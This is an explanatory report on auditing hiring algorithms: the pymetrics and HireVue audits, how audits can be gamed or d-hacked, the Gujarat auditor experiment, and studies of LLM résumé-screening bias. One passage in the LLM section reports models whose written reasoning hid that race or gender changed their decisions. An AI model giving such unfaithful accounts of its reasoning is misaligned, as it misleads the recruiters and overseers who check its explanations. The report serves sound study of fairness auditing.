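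Wilson and his colleagues wrote that pymetrics had passed, but they listed many things they had not examined. They did not study whether the games identify good workers; "I'm not a cognitive scientist," Wilson told HR Brew. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard, and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They made no claim about models that the company customised for a client.

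Wilson and colleagues also did not audit what happened after a model's release. Every test they checked used the company's own test group, made up of past players who had chosen to answer the survey. They warned that these people might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, so the results could be misleading. They thought the danger was limited because pymetrics said it retested its models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they had no evidence of their own that it did this.

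### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the data that the first audit lacked. Their records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto or rewrite the findings.

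The researchers first pooled all the applications from people who had stated their race. The models had recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No group's ratio was below 0.8, a result consistent with an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers.

They then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that aims to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the positions flagged.

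| Group | Pooled rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | Group's applications to those positions | Extra recommendations at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 39,986 (25.9%) | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 5,232 (0.8%) | 1,519 |

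The last column shows how many more applications the models would have recommended if each group had matched the most recommended group at the positions concerned. The total for Black and Asian applicants is about 40,000. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, which is 17.6 percent of those tested.

The 82 positions drew far more than their share of Black applicants, partly because some positions are much more popular than others. A gap is also easier to show as significant when a position has many applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes the 26 and 15 percent as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. Counted by person, 30.7 percent of Black applicants and 18.5 percent of Asian applicants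 applied to at least one such position.

The researchers also tested the combinations of race and sex that the first audit had excluded. Nearly 44 percent of applications from Black women, and 35 percent of those from Black men, went to positions where the model recommended their group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most recommended group.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, and 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each.

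| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71, against white applicants |
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0.71, against Black applicants |
| Both | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the two gaps cancel out when the jobs are pooled, giving a ratio of 1. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, made this point with warehouse and finance jobs in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, and said the team had found roughly this. But such complete reversals must have been rare, because only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

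Pooling can also hide a gap that favors the same group in every job. In the next example, both models disadvantage Black applicants, but more of the Black applicants apply for the job that is easier to get.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 340 of 680 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 80 of 320 (25%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.71 |
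| Both | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 1.00 |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Nobody in the second example benefits from the bias, and the pooled ratio is still 1.00.

The study's figures show some offsetting of this kind. The 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.4 percent of all applications from Black applicants, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and white applicants, so part of the shortfall disappears in the pooled figure. Other models may have favoured Black applicants, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions where the models recommended most people. White applicants were also not always the most recommended group.

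Grouping similar jobs together can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. For computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one position in six had adverse impact against them.

The federal Guidelines and pymetrics's internal instructions both call for assessing selection job by job. The company's guide, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, required staff to calculate the ratios separately for each combination of position and location. The pooled analysis that pymetrics published was less demanding than this procedure. New York's guidance does not require the stricter procedure either, and it lets auditors merge records from several employers.

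### What the figures leave open

Most applicants had not stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues could not test positions where too few had, and they expect they undercounted adverse impact. For a single position, though, the result could overstate or understate adverse impact if the applicants who answered the survey differ from those who didn't.

The applicants were also spread around the world. Only 16 percent gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. A ratio below 0.8 is informative anywhere, but US law will not apply to every position in the study. Where it does apply, showing adverse impact is only the first step in a case. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not assess whether the models picked good workers or whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available.

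They also observed recommendations, not hires. Treating "do not recommend" as a rejection is plausible at such volumes, but the records don't show what each employer did. The findings may not apply to résumé screeners or language models, and the data end in 2022, the year pymetrics changed owners.

Nobody knows what caused the gaps, as Dan Jurafsky, another co-author, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She gave Smith the example of the balloon game, where a person living in poverty may have good reason to avoid risks that a richer person would take. The first audit offers some support. When Wilson and colleagues compared racial groups on individual game features, 18 to 33 percent of the comparisons showed significant differences, depending on the statistical test. Bana also suspects that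 the models learned from workforces that were not very diverse.

The company bases its defence on its testing before release and its later checks on real applicants. Its researchers have also argued that its tool should be compared with the standardised tests employers already use, many of which have a large disparate impact of their own. This is a fair point about what an employer should buy, but it does not address the finding about individual positions. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

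### Rejection by every employer

Researchers call it an *algorithmic monoculture* when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They worry that a person rejected by one employer's software will fare no better elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues use the term *systemic rejection* for cases where an applicant is not recommended for any position she applies to.

The risk comes partly from pymetrics' design. The company stores each person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so a second employer does not get a new assessment. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, though few people applied to two companies that shared one.

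Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They asked how often it would happen if the decisions were statistically independent. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of getting no recommendation from $k$ positions is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

On average, the models turned down 41.8 percent of applications. If four positions each turned people down independently at that rate, all four would turn down the same person $0.418^4$, or 3.1 percent, of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the paper's baseline uses each position's actual rate. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent represents about 20 people, but the share who got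 none was above the paper's baseline for every number of applications.

To test whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with every model it could still run, which gave results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone in the sample got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or 11 percent.

But no one applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they took the models that had assessed her and added any model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew applications at random from each person's set. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. And a recommendation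 only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter considers.

It is less clear how much of the difference the software caused. Two careful recruiters working separately would still agree about many applicants, because some people are better qualified than others. The baseline counts all such agreement as excess. The researchers contrast their results with the Kline, Rose and Walters experiment, where rejections were close to independent. But the résumés in that experiment were equally strong by design, so employers had less to agree about. Bommasani and colleagues accept that their lack of data on applicants' quality weakens the finding about systemic rejection, though not the finding about adverse impact.

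### Do shared algorithms exclude more people?

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the 2026 study, argued in earlier work that monoculture wrongs the people it shuts out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that monoculture doesn't necessarily shut out more people than the alternative.

If 90 firms each fill one job from the same 100 candidates, 10 people are left without work whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. With the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. With different rankings, someone could come second on all 90 lists and get nothing, if each firm has a different favourite. In either case, rejection by one firm does not imply rejection by the rest.

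Creel's argument concerns an earlier step. She holds that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human considers their applications, and that under monoculture the same people miss out on that consideration everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that human consideration is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They add that applicants had a chance before the screening, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began.

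Another version of the objection is that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this unlikely, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications or recent work. This defence is weaker for pymetrics than for algorithms in general, because a person who plays the games badly once is judged on those results by every other pymetrics employer for most of a year, whatever she learns in the meantime.

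Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to an objection about information. Several independent algorithms make different mistakes, so together they can identify good candidates better than one algorithm. They describe a model in which each of two firms does better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, yet the average quality of the people the two firms hire goes down. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the benefit, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

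Hedden and Raghavan's main argument refutes the claim that monoculture must increase the number of people without jobs. It does not resolve the concern about racial gaps, because a shared algorithm can change who is without a job even if the number stays the same. They accept that a single algorithm with an extreme bias against a group would exclude that group everywhere. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The 2026 study partly supports this, since one company held the records for 156 employers.

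### How both audits can be accurate

The Northeastern team established that the software ran the four-fifths test as described, and that the test was an obstacle to releasing a biased model. But the test used past players, and retraining a model until it passes guarantees the ratio only for the people in the test group. If the Black applicants for a particular job differ from the Black players in that group, perhaps in age, country or the kind of work they seek, the same model can have a ratio of 0.85 before release and 0.70 in use, even if the code works exactly as the auditors found.

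The yearly retest on real applicants was supposed to catch such cases, but the 2026 data don't show whether it did. If pymetrics found a problem and replaced the model, the applications that the old model had already scored would still count towards the adverse impact. The retests may also have missed some positions, or the company may not have run them as promised, and neither team examined the retests.

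An employer that bought the software in 2021 could truthfully say that independent experts had audited it, but would not have known the impact ratio for its own jobs. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. She advises employers to check whom the algorithm screens out for each position, and to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage, whatever their scores, to see how they do.

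## HireVue and the ways an audit can be gamed

HireVue sells recorded video interviews and software that scores them. Like pymetrics, it hired outside auditors in 2020 and publicised a favourable result. But its auditors looked at one use of one type of assessment, and they relied on documents and conversations instead of testing the models or analysing applicants' data themselves.

### Scored interviews and a federal complaint

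In a HireVue interview, the applicant gets a recorded question and a set time to prepare, then answers on camera without a live interviewer. If the employer adds automated scoring, a language model interprets a transcript of the answer and another model scores the applicant on various competencies, according to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025). Some older models also used facial movements. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that only about 20 percent of customers used the predictive scoring. The others had people review the videos.

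In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. EPIC's *In re HireVue* accuses the company of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance and of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. According to Bloomberg Law, EPIC wanted the FTC to stop the scoring until HireVue changed its practices, and to make the company publish its algorithm. The FTC confirmed receiving the complaint but declined to say more.

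HireVue rejected this picture of its product. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, Lindsey Zuloaga, its head of data science, said software that judged people just by watching them talk "would be a horrible model if it were true". Another supporter of the software argued in the same article that an employer can't interview 1,000 people and evaluate them all consistently without an algorithm.

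### What ORCAA examined

HireVue commissioned its audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, which did the work in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career applicants, which combine recorded answers with games and produce scores in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. In the use case ORCAA considered, the employer invites the highest-ranked applicants to an interview, rejects the lowest-ranked, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

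ORCAA calls the audit "an extended conversation". Its staff read HireVue's documentation and interviewed HireVue teams, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. Together with HireVue, they then ranked the concerns and agreed on a list of fixes. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

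The report discloses its limits. It excludes custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or tenure from a client's own records. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of which fixes it had completed. It judged accuracy only by whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. If the reviewers marked down people with strong accents, a model could meet that standard by copying them.

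The report also explains that HireVue's own rule is to withhold an assessment from release only if the evidence of adverse impact is both practically and statistically significant. Suppose 25 of 50 men and 18 of 50 women pass. The impact ratio is 0.72, but the sample is small and $z$ is only 1.4, so the result counts as inconclusive. HireVue would then keep monitoring the assessment or gather more data. It would also advise the client not to reject anyone on the basis of the assessment, but this protects applicants only if the client takes that advice.

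One of the fixes shows how a measured gap can close without any clear benefit to applicants. HireVue sent about 5 percent of videos to human scorers because they contained too little to score automatically. The rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, then let the algorithm score such answers. This eliminated the gap in referral rates, but ORCAA doesn't say whether those applicants scored better or worse as a result.

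### What HireVue announced

HireVue published the result on January 12, 2021. HireVue (2021) said in its press release that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day, Zuloaga (2021) also called the assessment representative, but added that ORCAA saw it as complex and challenging. Zuloaga's addition is accurate, since ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a case that raised hard questions. Brookings still concluded that the press release misrepresented the audit, and that the audit had not covered the models most likely to be biased.

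Anyone who wanted to read the eight-page report had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Most people would therefore have seen the quotation in the press release without the report's qualifications.

ORCAA's defence of its client is reasonable but limited. Nobody required HireVue to commission an audit, most companies don't, and documented models are easier to examine than recruiters' private judgements. The audit also identified real problems, including a gap in HireVue's testing. The company had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but not those of people with different regional accents, and it agreed to investigate how accents affect transcription.

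### The end of facial analysis

The same press release announced that HireVue had dropped visual analysis from new assessments in early 2020. HireVue had made this decision before the audit and described it as independent, though readers could easily mistake it for a result of the audit. The company said language models had improved so much that facial data no longer added significant predictive power. EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. TechTarget reports that HireVue later stopped analysing tone of voice too, again saying that it no longer helped prediction.

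Existing models kept their visual features until their annual review. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) gives a later end date for this phase-out, February 2023, two years after the announcement. HireVue says it had by then retired all the interview models covered by the settlement, which allegedly analysed applicants' faces or voices in violation of the Illinois biometric privacy law. The company denies collecting biometric data covered by the law, and no court has found a violation. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in June 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for October 28.

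### The complaint for D.K.

In March 2025 the ACLU of Colorado filed a complaint with the state's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and earned a bonus every year. In 2024 she applied for a promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview.

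The ACLU alleges that parts of D.K.'s interview had no subtitles and that Intuit did not provide the human captioning she asked for. Intuit rejected her after the interview, and her feedback advised her to "practice active listening". The ACLU also argues that automated scoring probably put her at a disadvantage. It cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong when deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke. Intuit's own software had earlier misrecognized D.K.'s speech on customer calls and flagged her for departing from her script, and Intuit responded by moving her to text chat.

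HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint "is entirely without merit" because Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the claims about biased scoring fail, but the claims about subtitles and captioning do not depend on AI. D.K. could not have determined herself whether AI was used, because applicants see the same kind of recorded interview whether software or a person evaluates it.

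The ORCAA audit would not have helped D.K. much in either case. ORCAA noted that HireVue usually had no data on disability, so the audit could not calculate a ratio for deaf applicants. HireVue planned to tell candidates to contact the employer about accommodations before they started. Four years later, according to the ACLU, the email inviting D.K. to the interview gave only an address for technical support.

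No decision on D.K.'s charge is public, and the case page kept by her co-counsel, Public Justice (*D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*), lists no outcome. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC gave its offices until the end of September 2025 to close investigations of charges that alleged only disparate impact. But D.K. also alleges that Intuit failed to accommodate her, and the Colorado agency enforces state law.

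### Six places to bend an audit

*Audit gaming* means choosing the scope, data, metric, auditor or publication of an audit so that the result looks better than the practice. It doesn't require a false statement. A company can also do it without much thought, by making the convenient choice each time. The HireVue case and the earlier ones suggest six such choices:

1. The product and its use. A vendor can submit its safest product, or a use in which a low score does little harm. Customers may then assume that the result applies to everything it sells.
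2. The data. Pooling many jobs can hide a gap in one of them, and past test takers may not resemble new applicants. A group that nobody records, such as deaf applicants, has no ratio at all.
3. The metric and cut-off. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of running many fairness tests and reporting only those with good results. A cut-off at the median can likewise hide a gap among the top tenth.
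4. The model version. An auditor may examine the newest model while clients still use an older one, or the vendor may change the model afterwards, as developers of LLMs often do.
5. The auditor. A company can approach several firms and hire the one that asks for the least data, or replace an auditor who was too strict.
6. Publication. A company can withhold a bad report, as some New York employers reportedly did, or publish a good one behind a legal agreement and describe it too generously.

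Brookings proposes rules that would limit several of these choices. Auditors would draw a random sample of a vendor's models, perhaps with separate samples for games and interviews. Vendors would have to keep deployed versions of their models and the relevant data. Auditors would have direct access to data, code or models, and would check what they received for manipulation. Brookings suggests that, under clear standards, the HireVue exercise might count as a case study or a review rather than an audit.

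### D-hacking

A vendor can also produce a misleading pass before the audit begins. Developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but differ in their selection rates for each group. If they keep trying models until one passes the fairness test, that model may be fairer, or it may have passed by chance on that particular sample. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named the practice after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. D-hacking can be accidental or deliberate.

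Suppose that every model a vendor builds would select 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants in the long run, a ratio of 0.70. The vendor tests each model on 200 people from each group. By luck alone, a model has a probability $p$ of about 0.13 of reaching 0.8 in the test. If the test results were independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ models passes would be

$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

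| Models tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 94% |

A vendor that tries 20 models will almost certainly find one that passes and can be released. That model's ratio among new applicants will still be about 0.70. An auditor who reruns the test on the same 400 people will get the same passing result and may see nothing wrong.

Real searches are less hopeless than this. Models tested on the same people tend to pass or fail together, so 20 models give fewer than 20 independent chances. Some models are also truly fairer than others. Let $\mu$ be the average long-run ratio of all the models, $\tau$ the spread of their long-run ratios, and $\sigma$ the typical error from testing on a limited sample. If both the spread and the errors are roughly normal, a model with a test result of $r$ has an expected long-run ratio of

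$$\mu + (r-\mu)\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the models' ratios in use average 0.70, with a spread of 0.05. With 200 people per group, the sampling error is about 0.084, so a model that scores 0.85 in the test would have an expected ratio of about 0.74 in use. A larger test group makes the search much safer. With 2,000 people per group, the error falls to about 0.027 and the expected ratio rises to 0.82.

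Disparate-impact law gives vendors good reason to search among models, because it favours an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The search can turn up a model that looks fair only in the sample used to choose it. The remedy is to test the chosen model on people whose data was not used to choose it. Gillis planned simulations of this kind in the Data Science Institute's *Project d-hacking* (2022), expecting that the fairest model in the first sample could do worse in the second.

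Even when an audit uses new test takers, they still have to resemble the applicants. The usual test group at pymetrics was large enough to make a good result by chance unlikely, but it consisted of people who had previously played its games.

### When auditors work for someone else

Most of the six choices are easier to make when the audited company hires and pays the auditor. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms offered algorithmic reviews. Brookings points out that an auditor who clears a discriminatory algorithm shares no liability unless the contract requires it.

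The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. There were already safeguards: auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

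All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half of them in each region for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits are called back-checks.
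- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks found. The new arrangement closed 50 to 70 percent of that gap.

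Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In response, those plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

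The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The researchers found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

The lesson about false reporting applies to hiring audits better than the lesson about pollution does. A second auditor with the same applicant records could recalculate an impact ratio, much as the agency repeated a reading. Such back-checks would catch invented data, careless arithmetic and rows chosen for their good results. They would not catch a narrow scope if both auditors received the same instructions, so someone other than the vendor would have to choose the product, jobs and cut-off. The plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator punished high readings, but New York's law attaches no penalty to a bad ratio,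 so more truthful audits might not change employers' behaviour there.

### Audits by a regulator, and terms for AI evaluators

A regulator can also do the audit itself. Groves and colleagues note that some national regulators in Australia and the Netherlands have the power to audit algorithms. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name, and the ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

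The ICO did not depend on these companies for future work, and it decided what to publish. It could also compare several providers, while ORCAA saw only one. But the companies had agreed to the audits, and the report combined the findings without naming the company behind each problem, so employers could not use it to tell which vendors to avoid. They could still learn what to ask a vendor. The ICO was also checking compliance with data protection law, so its report does not replace impact ratios from real hiring.

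Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop large language models, have recently set terms for their own outside evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond the documents and interviews that ORCAA relied on at HireVue. Both developers still chose their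 own evaluators, whereas the plants in Gujarat's new arrangement could not.

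## Auditing language models that screen résumés

Pymetrics and HireVue built their models for hiring, and each model stayed the same until the company replaced it. An employer can instead rent a general-purpose large language model and tell it in plain English what to look for. Editing one sentence of those instructions can change who gets an interview, and so can a new version from the model's developer. Researchers have tested these models many times without an employer's help, but have reached different conclusions about which applicants the models favour.

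### How an LLM screens a résumé

Suppose an insurer wants to screen applicants for a claims job. It could send a model each résumé, along with the job description and instructions such as those in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). These instructions tell the model to judge experience, skills, seniority and education as a neutral evaluator, to explain its reasoning step by step, and not to judge anyone on protected attributes such as race or gender. The model returns a score, and the insurer can advance everyone above a cut-off.

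The insurer could also ask for a different kind of answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six kinds: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The researchers wrote one résumé for each of 14 job descriptions, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones to make 210 résumés in all. Four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) assessed each résumé 20 times, because the answers varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

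Whether the researchers asked for a score or a yes-or-no answer affected what they could detect. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still answered "shortlist" every time. The cut-off score that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer that switches models but keeps its cut-off at 60 may be applying a different standard.

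An auditor has to test the model version, instructions, type of answer and cut-off together. A result for one combination may not hold for another, even if both use the same model.

### Name tests across model generations

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe an audit they published in 2024. They added names associated with Black or white men or women to 554 résumés, then used three embedding models to compare the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a résumé counts as a good match if its numbers are close to those of the job description. The researchers selected the closest 10 percent of résumés for each job.

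The audit tested each of three models on nine occupations, for 27 tests in total. White-associated names did significantly better in 85 percent of the tests and Black-associated names in 9 percent. Men's names did better in 52 percent and women's in 11 percent. Black men's names never did as well as white men's. These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show how large the gaps were. To reflect the US population, the audit used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, so name frequency may explain some of the difference.

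In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 chat models from eight developers. For each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings, they created four pairs of applicants, 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to whether that applicant should get a phone interview.

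| Model | Released | Gap in favour of white names (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by about as much as employers did in the Kline, Rose and Walters experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for the number of tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

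Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral, but they did not test this explanation. One model is also weak evidence about a generation of models. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested in 2024 still favoured white names, so the direction of bias depends on more than a model's age.

These gaps are net figures. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443:

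$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%$$

Llama-3.1-8B treated the two names differently in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. Its gap of 3.01 percentage points implies that roughly 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name. Most of these differences cancel out in the overall gap, but in each case the model rejected an applicant under one name and advanced the same applicant under the other.

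A small audit could easily miss a gap the size of GPT-3.5-turbo's. With 24,024 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.3 points. With 500 pairs, it would be about 2.1 points, as large as the gap, and the auditor would find a significant difference only about half the time.

### Bias that appears with realistic context

A model that shows little bias in a simple name test can show more in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés from IT workers along with instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version of the test, four open-weight models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 points. When the researchers added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, all four models favoured Black applicants, one by 11 points. Marks works for Anthropic,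 whose Claude models were among those tested.

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same company details. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions also limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates. Deleting phrases such as the mention of people from all backgrounds in Meta's text made little difference. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

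The models' explanations did not reveal that race or gender had influenced their decisions. In one setting, changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them, so a recruiter who checked it for prejudice would have found none.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by editing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They compared average activations for texts that signalled different races or genders, which gave them a direction $u$ that separates the groups. They then moved each activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

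$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. But it requires access to a model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model generally don't have.

Bias also depends on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked what salary each applicant should expect. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male ones. When both versions used the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one when the models were told to act as a senior HR expert. An employer that used LLMs both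 to shortlist and to set pay could favour women at the first step and men at the second.

### Gaps that the test creates

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show how an audit can produce a false alarm. They wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney, varying only the section on activities and interests, which could hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When nine open-weight models had to choose between two résumés, the selection rates implied an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. This would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the apparent bias disappeared.

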